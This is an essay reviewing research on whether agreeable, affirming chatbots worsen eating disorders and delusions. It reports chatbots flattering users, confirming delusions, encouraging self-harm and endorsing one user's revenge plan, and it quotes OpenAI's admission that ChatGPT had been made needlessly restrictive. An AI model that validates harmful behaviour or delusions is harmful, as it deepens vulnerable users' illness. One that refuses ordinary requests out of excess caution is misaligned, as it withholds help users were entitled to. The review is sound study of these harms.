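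Too much vigilance can irritate users even when the diagnosis is right. One WellnessBot user was upset that her mother had been angry with her for giving money to a charity. WellnessBot expressed sympathy, then asked whether she had been purging. When another user said that her eyelids felt heavy, it reminded her that she tended to binge when tired. The researchers regard such prompts as well-timed support, and these women had signed up for help with an eating disorder and listed their own warning signs. But someone using a general chatbot might reasonably feel insulted by the same question.

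Users of general chatbots have also complained about coldness and caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many said the new model felt cold. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and said it was making GPT-5 warmer. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions in most cases and to treat adults like adults. These complaints show that users resent a loss of warmth, but they aren't evidence that the warmth was good for them. OpenAI had already had to rein in GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

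The argument from autonomy goes further. Adults may diet, fast for religious reasons or eat in ways that others think unwise, and a chatbot that treats such choices as symptoms is presumptuous. Supporters can extend this argument to people who know they are ill but are not ready to stop. Some of the people Feuston and colleagues interviewed valued harm reduction, meaning advice on limiting physical damage while someone still has an eating disorder. Christy, who purges, thought she would have hurt herself much more without it. A chatbot that discussed only recovery would not have given her this advice.

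Autonomy is a weaker reason for affirming a user's choice when illness may be driving it. Downs's behaviour made sense to him while he was ill, so he would presumably have told a chatbot that he was choosing freely. Respect for a user's choices is a reason to answer questions and avoid lecturing, but it does not oblige a chatbot to admire those choices.

### Affirming the feeling without the behaviour

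People who want better filters, different training or more clinical caution can accept most of this evidence. They argue that a chatbot can affirm a feeling without affirming the behaviour, as reply B does. The laboratory studies support this argument, because the experimenters validated how people felt about a task or a rejection and never praised what anyone had done.

One WellnessBot user's case shows that a person can keep talking to a chatbot after a frank answer. She asked how vomiting after a binge affects the mind. WellnessBot replied that the habit harms mental health and can become a secret that isolates people. She said this made perfect sense and that she was becoming more isolated herself. In her interview, she said she had not originally intended to stop, but these conversations had made her more wary of the behaviour.

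The distinction is harder to maintain when the user sees the behaviour as part of who they are. Suppose a user writes that being strict about food is the only thing they have ever been good at. A chatbot could say that the strictness seems to mean a lot to them, and ask what they have given up for it. The user may hear the question as an attack on the one thing they value in themselves, or hear the sympathy as approval and ignore the question.

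*I Need Someone to Help Me Build Up My Strength*, a review of patients' experiences with dietitians, includes a patient whose dietitian told her, "I really want to help you." She responded, "I'm afraid you will manage to help me." She wanted to triumph over hunger and thought the dietitian wanted to make her weak. The dietitian was already being kind, so a warmer tone would not have solved the problem, which was that they disagreed about the goal. A chatbot in the same position would have to either endorse the illness or accept that the user will feel opposed.

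A chatbot can still affirm other things about the person. One patient quoted by Krueger and colleagues said that other people had stopped her from seeing friends and playing sport, which left her grades and her body as her only identity. A chatbot that asked about the rest of her life would offer recognition that did not depend on her staying ill. None of these studies tested such replies, but P19's case suggests that they are possible. The suggestion that led her husband to look into hospital treatment was supportive, and it would have worked just as well if WellnessBot had never praised her for holding back.

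## Whether supportive talk can worsen an eating disorder

Much of the argument about filters, training and caution matters less if praise like reply A does not make people more ill. The WellnessBot trial could not settle whether it does, but people with eating disorders were praising one another online long before chatbots existed, and researchers have studied the effects for two decades.

### How members support one another

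The University of Cincinnati's *UC Research Uncovers a Secret Society Connecting Through the Internet* (2011) summarises a study led by communication researcher Stephen Haas of public pro-anorexia websites and blogs. The researchers read material from late 2006 and early 2007, mostly by writers they believed to be white women and girls aged 13 to 26. Members confessed to eating too much or exercising too little, called themselves worthless, swapped advice and encouraged one another with affectionate messages.

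When a member wrote that she was weak or worthless, the others accepted it and often confessed failings of their own. Haas and his colleagues thought this habit was unique to these groups. Winecoff and Klyman's experts worried about this kind of agreement.

Encouragement also presents symptoms as achievements. Suppose a forum member writes that her refusal to eat dinner made her sister cry, and the others reply that her sister will never understand how strong she is. The reply is kind, but it treats not eating as strength and gives her a reason to ignore her sister. Ward (2007), in *'I Love You to the Bones'*, found that members of a real forum offering support without judgement described anorexia as a source of stability and control.

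Gavin, Rodham and Poyer (2008), in *The presentation of "pro-anorexia" in online group interactions*, analysed posts on another forum. They argue that members' replies made pro-anorexic thoughts and behaviour seem normal, and that sharing a secret bound the group together. They conclude that this made members less likely to tell friends and family. That would be a serious harm, since so many people with eating disorders never seek help, but the researchers inferred it from the posts and did not measure whom members told.

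Osler and Krueger (2021), in *ProAna Worlds*, argue that members stay on pro-anorexia sites after learning the diet tips because the sites also offer company and a shared set of beliefs. Members accuse newcomers of faking if they seem to want only diet advice, and some groups throw them out. One site warned that "only the most dedicated are welcome here". A member who starts to recover may therefore fear losing the people who understand her best.

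The groups vary more than this suggests. Osler and Krueger note that many of the sites also contain encouragement to recover, and the talk is not always warm. A review by Mento, Silvestri and colleagues (2021), *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females*, describes an analysis of one forum in which members who wrote about shame generally got negative replies. Members who got negative replies went on to use more words for shame, anxiety and embarrassment, while those who got positive replies used slightly fewer. The positive replies may well have relieved members' shame, but these findings don't show how they affected members' eating.

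Ndour and Foulkes (2025) reviewed 61 publications in *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications* and suggest that likes and admiring comments on social media could teach young people to associate their symptoms with approval. They say this is partly an inference from what psychologists know about adolescents, who are especially sensitive to social rewards.

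### Experiments with websites

Studies of forum talk can show what members write to one another, but not how it affects them. Experiments are better at showing effects because the researchers decide who sees which material.

Eating Disorders Review's *Pondering Pro-Anorexia Websites* (2007) describes an experiment by Anna Bardone-Cone and Kamila Cass at the University of Missouri. After looking at more than 300 pro-anorexia websites, they built a typical one, with a statement of beliefs, tips, a chat board and a picture gallery. They then randomly assigned 235 female students to spend 25 minutes on the pro-anorexia site (84 students), a fashion site with average-sized models (76) or a home décor site (75).

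Afterwards, the women who had seen the pro-anorexia site were in a worse mood than the others. They had lower social self-esteem, felt less confident about their appearance and thought of themselves as heavier. They also said the site had made them more likely to exercise and think about their weight that day or the next. The fashion site had much weaker effects, so looking at pictures of women does not by itself explain the result. But the women were reporting feelings and predictions, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

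In *Impact of exposure to pro‐eating disorder websites on eating behaviour*, Jett, LaPorte and Wanchisn (2010) had female students with no history of an eating disorder spend an hour and a half on pro-eating-disorder sites, sites about healthy eating and exercise, or tourism sites. The women who saw the pro-eating-disorder sites cut their food intake by about a fifth over a week, and the change lasted for three weeks after the study.

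The university's press release on Newswise, *Pro Eating Disorder Website Viewings Encourage Dangerous Calorie Drop in College Women*, reports that 90 students began the study and 73 finished. Of the 25 who saw the pro-eating-disorder sites, 21 ate less afterwards. The students' intake was measured from food diaries, and people who have just read about restricting food may record less than they eat. Still, this is the most direct evidence that such sites can change behaviour, at least for a few weeks.

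The women in Jett's study reported using tips from the sites to eat less. This suggests that the tips were a cause, although the encouragement around the tips may have made the women more willing to try them.

*A Meta‐Analysis Examining the Influence of Pro‐Eating Disorder Websites on Body Image* (Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues, 2016) found nine studies of exposure to these sites and pooled their results. The table gives effects in standard deviations, the same unit as Tessa's effect of about 0.2. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

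| Outcome | Studies | Effect | Share of unexposed people who would score below the average exposed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mood | 3 | 1.00 | 84% |
| Dieting | 6 | 0.68 | 75% |
| Dissatisfaction with one's body | 5 | 0.41 | 66% |
| Bulimic symptoms | 4 | 0.22, not statistically significant | – |

The effects on mood and dieting are large for research of this kind, but few studies have measured them. Those studies looked at exposure to whole websites, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from kind words rather than from pictures or advice.

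*Pro-Eating Disorder Websites and Female Body Dissatisfaction* (Brill, 2005), an undergraduate thesis, tested the text of pro-eating-disorder sites without the images. Women read either that text or passages from books of nutritional advice. The pro-eating-disorder text did not make readers less satisfied with their bodies. The two groups differed afterwards only because those who read the nutrition books became more satisfied. Women who were already unhappy with their bodies seemed to react worse to the pro-eating-disorder text, though this difference could have been chance. The study was small and measured only body dissatisfaction, but it suggests that pictures may cause much of the sites' effect on body dissatisfaction.

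The experiments with students have a more basic limitation as evidence about affirmation, because the students read messages between strangers and nobody praised anything they had done themselves. Most of the women were also presumably well, whereas the people who join these groups often are not. *Pro Eating Disorder Communities on Social Networking Sites* (Juarascio, Shoaib and Timko, 2010) points out that the effect on people with active eating disorders is "not that straightforward", because taking part makes them feel more understood.

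### Following members over time

In *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss*, Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer (2021) followed members of r/proed, the Reddit forum whose closure upset several of the people Feuston and colleagues interviewed. Members could display their height, current weight and desired weight beside their usernames. The researchers collected these details for 15 months, until Reddit banned the forum in November 2018.

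Of the 5,372 members who displayed such details, the researchers had to exclude 4,101 who had given their weight only once. They also removed others with impossible figures, such as one who had apparently grown five centimetres in a day. That left 1,170 people, whose average starting weight was in the healthy range for their height.

The researchers modelled how each member's body mass index, or BMI (weight adjusted for height), changed from week to week. BMI fell by 0.087 points a week on average, or roughly a quarter of a kilogram for someone of average height in the group. Even members who were already seriously underweight lost some weight. Desired weight fell too, but only about a sixth as fast.

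More active members lost weight faster. A typical member wrote about three posts or comments a week, but a few wrote hundreds, so one standard deviation of activity was about 30 a week. In the model, someone who wrote about 30 more a week than the average member would lose weight more than twice as fast.

Feldhege and colleagues add that the model predicted weight gain for members with low activity, so taking part would seem to determine whether members gained or lost weight. The published figures do not seem to support this. A member would have to write a negative number of posts to be a full standard deviation below the average. According to the model's coefficients, a member who wrote nothing would still lose weight, at about two-thirds of the average rate.

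Feldhege and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results "strongly support" the view that these groups are harmful, and that the benefits seem negligible by comparison. The study had no comparison group of similar people who had not joined. People who join a forum about losing weight usually want to lose weight, and many would have done so without it. The researchers also say that their design cannot establish cause and that they could not identify what produced the weight loss.

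The direction of cause is also unclear. Someone whose illness is getting worse may post more because food has taken over her thoughts, and losing weight may give her more to report. Members whose weight stayed the same or who recovered may also have had less reason to update their details, and so dropped out of the data. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok, describes an experiment that followed people for nine weeks and found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. People who are more ill seem to seek this material out, whatever effect it then has on them.

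The finding that members' desired weights moved closer together has a similar problem. Feldhege and colleagues suggest that members adjusted to one another or to the same pictures, but people who start with an unusually high or low figure tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nobody has influenced them. Also, if encouragement were driving members' goals down, the most active members should have lowered theirs fastest, which the researchers expected but did not find.

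In *A Warm Welcome Matters!*, Cunha, Weber and Pappa (2017) tested the effect of replies more directly, using r/loseit, an ordinary weight-loss forum. They paired newcomers' first posts that were similar in topic and emotional tone. One post in each pair had at least four comments and the other had three or fewer. Newcomers with more comments were more likely to return. Among those who returned and displayed their progress, those with more comments reported losing nine pounds (about four kilograms) more. They had not stayed much longer or posted much more, so differences in activity do not explain the result.

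If attention from strangers helps people on r/loseit lose weight, it could do the same for someone who should not be losing any. But the study counted comments without measuring whether they were kind, so some may have been advice or criticism. It also compared only newcomers who returned. Since comments affected who returned, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how determined they were. *From Posts to Progress*, a later study of the same forum, links steady weight loss to posting in threads set up by moderators, particularly those for progress updates. Routine and accountability might therefore matter as much as warmth.

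Members of r/proed and r/loseit use largely the same words in their comments, though the context often shows that their aims differ. "Well done" may encourage someone losing weight under a doctor's care on r/loseit, and someone with anorexia on r/proed. This fits the clinicians' view that risk depends on the person.

### What happens when outsiders disagree

If agreement keeps an eating disorder going, we might expect disagreement to help. Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues (2012) examined this in *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing*, using Flickr, a photo-sharing site where people who promoted anorexia and people who promoted recovery could comment on each other's pictures. Five researchers classified 319 users as pro-anorexia and 172 as pro-recovery. The team then checked which users stopped posting photographs related to anorexia for at least three months while continuing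 to post others.

Pro-anorexia users were more likely to stop posting their photographs when the comments came from other pro-anorexia users (61%) than when they came from pro-recovery users (46%). Those who received pro-recovery comments and stopped also took about three months longer to do so. Yom-Tov and colleagues conclude that the pro-recovery comments were counterproductive, perhaps because they made isolated people feel more alone.

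This result is often cited as a warning against lecturing, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Recovery supporters may have chosen to comment on the most committed or prominent users, who would have kept posting anyway. Users could also delete comments they disliked. The study recorded who commented but not what they wrote, so its data can't show whether a gentle question has a different effect from an insult. It also had no information about anyone's health, and a person can stop posting such pictures without getting better.

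The team's own statistical models also gave opposite results for different periods. Pro-anorexia users were slightly more likely to post another such photograph when they had received more comments from the recovery side in the previous 30 days, but less likely when they had received more of these comments over their whole history. This pattern could arise if users were briefly defiant and then gradually lost interest, or if the recovery side changed whom it approached.

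Osler and Krueger suggest why blunt disagreement might fail. They draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes groups that have not heard other views from groups that have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. New information can change the first kind. Members of the second already expect outsiders to object, so each objection seems to prove the group right. If a parent urges a member to eat, refusing becomes evidence of her strength. Nguyen thinks people leave such groups more easily with help from an outsider they have come to trust.

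This is a reason to gain someone's trust before challenging their beliefs, roughly as Bill's therapist does. It does not imply that the outsider should praise the behaviour in the meantime. Reply C, the refusal with a helpline number, is more like the objections that members expect.

In *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements* (2018), Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues showed advertisements to people who searched for pro-anorexia material on Bing. Some advertisements led to official sources of information on eating disorders. Others led to a pro-anorexia forum whose users, in the team's earlier research, had shown less harmful online behaviour than users of similar sites.

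People who saw advertisements for the forum later cut their searches for pro-anorexia material by 34%, compared with 15% for those who saw advertisements for the official sites. People who saw neither increased theirs by 57%. Searches for treatment rose in the forum group and fell in the official group. Taken at face value, this suggests that meeting people on their own terms works better than sending them to an authority.

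However, the forum group had only 87 people, while the official group had 1,676. Random assignment among the three sites would have put about a third of people in each group. Bing's advertising system probably influenced who saw which advertisement, so the groups may not have been alike. The comparison also includes everyone who saw an advertisement, and users clicked on fewer than one in a hundred. Most of the 87 probably never reached the forum through the advertisement, so its supportive atmosphere can hardly explain the change. Those who did may have stopped searching because they had found what they wanted.

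### Families who keep the peace

As with OCD, families often accommodate an eating disorder, for example by cooking separate meals, following the patient's rules about food or avoiding the subject to prevent a row. The psychiatrists Janet Treasure and Ulrike Schmidt list this among the factors that help keep anorexia going. Parents may do this without approving of the illness, because they are frightened of it and giving in is the quickest way to get everyone through the evening.

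This is more like the timetable without meals than reply A. The chatbot that writes the timetable arranges the week around the symptom, as a family might, without offering any praise.

Families whose relatives are most ill probably accommodate the most, so a link between accommodation and severity cannot show which causes which. A better test is to help families accommodate less and see whether the patient improves. Treasure's group did something close to this in a British trial called ECHO, published in 2015. They randomly assigned the families of 178 hospital patients with anorexia to usual care alone or usual care plus self-help training for the carers. After leaving hospital, patients whose carers were trained had slightly fewer symptoms and a slightly better quality of life.

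The training taught carers to communicate better and be less critical, as well as to stop going along with the illness, so any of these changes could have helped. ECHO is therefore modest evidence for combining warmth with a refusal to go along with the illness, but it is not evidence for confronting people. A parent can also act on that refusal by sitting with someone through a meal, which a chatbot cannot do.

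### How much of the harm comes from affirmation

Nobody has measured how much of the harm comes from affirmation. The experiments are good evidence that pro-eating-disorder websites can lower people's mood and make them diet more for a while. The tips are the most likely cause of the change in eating, since the women in Jett's study said they had used them. Pictures probably caused much of the dissatisfaction with their bodies. The TikTok review supports this, since it includes several experiments in which videos of thin or exercising women made viewers less satisfied with their bodies without anyone offering them support.

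The evidence that affirmation itself does harm comes mainly from what members write to each other, the link between activity and weight loss in r/proed, and the r/loseit study. Each has another plausible explanation. Affirmation is more likely to help prolong an existing illness than to start a new one, because praise for restriction means most to someone who already values restriction. If so, experiments on healthy students would tend to miss the effect.

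A direct test would have group members describe their day, then randomly give them replies that praised their food restriction, acknowledged only their feelings, or did neither. The researchers would exclude pictures and tips and measure symptoms for months. Praising restriction in people with anorexia would be unethical, which is probably why nobody has run this test. Feldhege and colleagues think even a long randomised trial of the groups themselves would be impractical.

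How far the research on groups applies to chatbots depends on which features they share.

| Feature | Pro-eating-disorder groups | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for restriction | Common, from people who share the illness | Possible, as WellnessBot's reply to P19 shows |
| Tips | Common | Against the rules of companies such as OpenAI, but ordinary dieting advice can slip through |
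| Pictures of thin bodies | Common | Absent from most text conversations |
| Competition | Members can compare weights and goals | No other members, though a chatbot can compare the user with other people |
| Conditional belonging | Members may reject someone who seems uncommitted | The user can recover without losing access |
| Distrust of outsiders | Often part of the group's beliefs | Not built in, but a chatbot may side with the user against relatives |
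| Secrecy | Members share a secret identity | Conversations are usually private |

On this comparison, a chatbot should be less dangerous than a pro-anorexia group. It lacks most of the pictures and competition, and a user who decides to eat more need not fear that it will reject her. If those features cause most of the harm in such groups, reply A on its own may do little harm.

But praise from a chatbot could be more convincing than praise from a group, because it seems to come from a neutral party. A member of r/proed knows that the person congratulating her has an eating disorder too, whereas one WellnessBot user assumed that the chatbot had learned from people who had recovered. A chatbot also answers every message within seconds, while a post in a forum may get no reply.

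*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who offer support in online health communities have started to post replies written with AI. A member might then receive chatbot-written praise from someone she regards as a friend.

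## Whether agreeable chatbots change beliefs and conduct

In experiments published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues had participants read advice about a quarrel, telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. Advice that took the reader's side made people surer that they were right, and the label made no significant difference. If chatbot praise carried extra weight because it seems to come from a neutral party, the label should have mattered, although the experiments did not test exactly that.

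These experiments are the best evidence so far that an agreeable reply can change what someone thinks. But they concern quarrels, and none of the participants were being treated for an illness.

### Experiments on quarrels

Before recruiting anyone, the team measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. Besides the statements about harmful actions described earlier, they used 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with these writers 51% of the time.

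On the requests for advice, human answers endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because the paper also reports the forum result as a difference from the human rate, which was zero in that case.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, and others to one that disapproved. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reported on 1,604 of the participants across the experiments, and the experiment with the labels brought the total to 2,405.

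The table shows how far the people who got agreeable replies differed from those who got critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

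In the live chat, participants rated themselves as more in the right after an agreeable conversation (about 5.2 on average) than after a critical one (about 4.2). They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour (about 4.4, compared with 4.9). In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

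People nevertheless preferred the agreeable replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it. Participants often called an agreeable model "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. In the experiment with the labels, agreement had a stronger effect on readers who saw the adviser as more objective. Praise may therefore be more persuasive when its source seems neutral, though labelling the source "AI" does not have this effect.

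In the comparison of warm and machine-like replies, a friendlier style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but taking their side did. For the invented exchange about skipped meals, this suggests that reply A's approval is more of a worry than its warmth, and that a chatbot could stay warm without approving, as reply B does.

Like the early research on validation, the experiments compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral group, so nobody can tell how much the agreeable replies raised people's confidence and how much the critical ones lowered it. Cheng's team also found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Users may likewise take it as approval when a chatbot writes them a timetable without meals.

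The researchers measured people's intentions right after the conversation but did not check whether anyone later apologised. The letters come closest to actual conduct, though the researchers treated that analysis as exploratory.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how often chatbots mislead people outside a laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, or lead the user to hand over a personal decision to the model.

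One Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them would count as severe distortion of reality. Such distortion was the most common severe problem, and the potential for it appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

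The rates varied widely by subject. The models classified about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health and wellness, as having at least moderate potential for one of the three problems. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

The researchers also reviewed summaries of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and found that it arose most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright invention. Typically, a user looked for confirmation, got it and built on it, so the belief became more elaborate as the conversation went on. One group of users took technical glitches and coincidences as signs of surveillance, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". This pattern closely resembles the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, except that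 these users were asking for agreement.

These figures all describe potential effects. To measure actual effects, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Some users thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Others reported that they had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief. A further 0.018% of conversations showed signs that users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

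The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. But the rates could also overstate the harm Claude caused, because a user who thanks a chatbot for confirming a conspiracy theory may already have firmly believed it. The grading is also imprecise. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but a one-level difference can mean "severe" instead of "moderate".

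In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received more thumbs-up than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and some may simply like being told what to do. Still, the result matches the stated preferences of Cheng's participants, and it comes from people using a real product for their own purposes.

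The low rates above leave out mild cases, so they probably don't cover reply A. The reply states no false belief, settles no moral question for the user and makes no decision for them. Under the researchers' definitions it would probably count as mild distortion at most, because they grade ordinary sycophancy as mild.

### Replies to people with delusions

Researchers looking for harm from agreement have studied delusions most closely. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Elaine Shen and her team tested how ChatGPT handles them. They wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis, such as suspicion or grandiosity, and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and structure. In August 2025 they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT.

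Two clinicians scored each reply from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate) without knowing which version had produced it. When their scores differed, Shen and colleagues averaged them and rounded down, which favoured the chatbot.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives the published result, in which the free version's odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high on these messages. For GPT-5, then the default for paying users, the odds were nine times as high. Some news reports give 26 for the free version, a figure from a different analysis in the preprint that modelled all three versions together.

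A 43-fold increase in the odds of a poor reply means that poor replies were less than 43 times as common. If 3% of the ordinary messages had received a poor reply, for example, about 57% of the psychotic ones would have, which is 19 times the rate. The estimates are also imprecise, and the plausible range for the free version is 18 to 113. GPT-5's range overlaps heavily with GPT-4o's, so the study cannot show that the newer model was safer.

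In an exploratory analysis, chatbots gave worse replies to messages showing grandiosity or disorganised speech than to those showing delusions. Grandiosity can look like confidence, just as pride in skipping a meal can look like healthy self-control. Chatbots may be more likely to affirm a symptom that sounds cheerful, though the study did not test that explanation.

The published scores combine affirming replies with other inappropriate ones, such as those that miss the symptom or recognise it without suggesting help. The study also used single messages, whereas people in trouble often talk to a chatbot for weeks.

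A later test used much longer conversations, in which a simulated user believed that reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, these ran to 116 turns, and GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest models. The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better, so chatbots do not inevitably agree with delusions. All of these models now have successors.

### What the chat logs contain

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 real users. The users or their families said the conversations had caused psychological harm. One of the 19 died by suicide. Every log contained signs of delusional thinking: some users thought they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others thought the chatbot was conscious.

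The researchers wrote 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, then had a language model apply them to every message. They checked 560 of its decisions against their own. The model's agreement with the researchers (kappa = 0.57) was close to the researchers' agreement with one another (0.61).

The chatbots attributed grand importance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an insight was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The 37.5% figure is more informative than the paper's overall rate of sycophancy, because the overall rate counts every reply that summarises what the user has said. Bill's therapist also began by summarising what Bill had said. The paper gives the overall rate as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

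Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10%, they encouraged self-harm or made it easier. Another 82 messages were about violence towards others, which the chatbots discouraged in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often they encouraged it.

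One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. It accepted both his belief and his plan, and a small change of tone would not have fixed that. A good therapist could have acknowledged his grief without accepting either.

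Conversations also tended to last more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Affectionate replies might keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot would probably talk for longer anyway.

Agreement and delusion grew together in the logs, but it is unclear which came first. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so they could not compare these users with people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which had an update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. The results might differ for other models.

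### What doctors have recorded

Medical records include people who never contacted a researcher or a journalist. In Denmark, a team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients. Østergaard blames chatbots' "inherent tendency to validate the user’s beliefs", particularly with delusions, but his team stresses that the records do not establish cause.

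Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients, and five patients had problems related to eating disorders. Privacy rules kept the researchers from describing individual cases, but they said the notes fitted earlier reports of chatbots helping people restrict or count calories. That sounds more like practical help than praise, so even these five cases may have little to do with affirmation. The same search found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

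In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report a larger American search that looked specifically at psychosis. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, they found 28 whose chatbot use had made psychosis worse, according to the patients' notes.

The researchers sorted these patients by the part the chatbot seemed to play. In 18 cases it was an "amplifier", which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it had become the object of a delusion. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and one case fitted no category. The pattern supports the view that agreement is more dangerous to people who are already becoming ill. But the raters worked from clinicians' notes, not the conversations,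 so they could not see whether or how often the chatbot had agreed.

Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, clinicians may ask new patients more about recent changes in their lives, and so hear about chatbots more often. The researchers also point out that 24 of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but far more people were using chatbots by then.

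The 28 patients make up 0.013% of those in the search. This percentage is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and many people with delusions never see a psychiatrist.

The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot supported delusional beliefs. The clinicians thought the chatbot had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but did not consider it the main cause of the psychosis.

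### Lawsuits

Some people who have sued OpenAI make much stronger claims about causation. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two American legal groups, filed seven suits whose allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide. They accused ChatGPT of emotional manipulation and of "supercharging AI delusions". A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

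Moore and colleagues note that OpenAI had already described changes to ChatGPT in August 2025, such as pointing users to crisis hotlines and passing conversations to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. The company also wanted ChatGPT to be more empathic, but empathy alone would not stop it from agreeing with a delusion.

The claims in the suits are allegations and cannot establish what caused anyone's illness or death. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, treat such filings as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of cause. Lawyers quote the messages that help their case, and readers of the complaint do not see the rest of the conversation. But if the suits go to trial, courts may examine complete chat logs alongside medical histories, a combination none of the studies described here had.

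### From quarrels to eating disorders

Cheng's result could well apply to eating, because in both situations people describe something they have done and the chatbot takes their side. Among other effects, agreeable replies made people less willing to change their own behaviour. A user who feels surer that skipping meals is admirable may likewise be less willing to eat or to tell a doctor.

The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why people became less willing to make amends. For example, someone with an eating disorder might complain to a chatbot about a parent who keeps pressing them to eat. A reply that sided with the user and ignored the parent's fear could deepen the quarrel and worsen the illness.

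But an eating disorder may be harder to influence than an opinion about a quarrel. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues asked about minor and ambiguous conflicts, partly so that people's views could change. Even so, agreement had a smaller effect on people discussing their own conflicts than on people imagining someone else's. It might have even less effect on a belief held for years. However, the experiment lasted only one conversation, while a user can get compliments from a chatbot every day.

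Research on patients does not yet fill this gap. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on how chatbots might harm mental health. Thirty-two were general discussions with no new data, and only seven dealt mainly with delusions or psychosis. The WellnessBot trial was too short to fill the gap and had no comparison group.

Moore and colleagues, however, describe a randomised trial in their review of earlier work in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used Therabot, a generative chatbot designed for therapy, improved more than those on a waiting list. This is good evidence that talking to a chatbot need not make such people worse. But the trial compared a whole treatment with no treatment, so it does not show whether praise for restricting food would make them worse.

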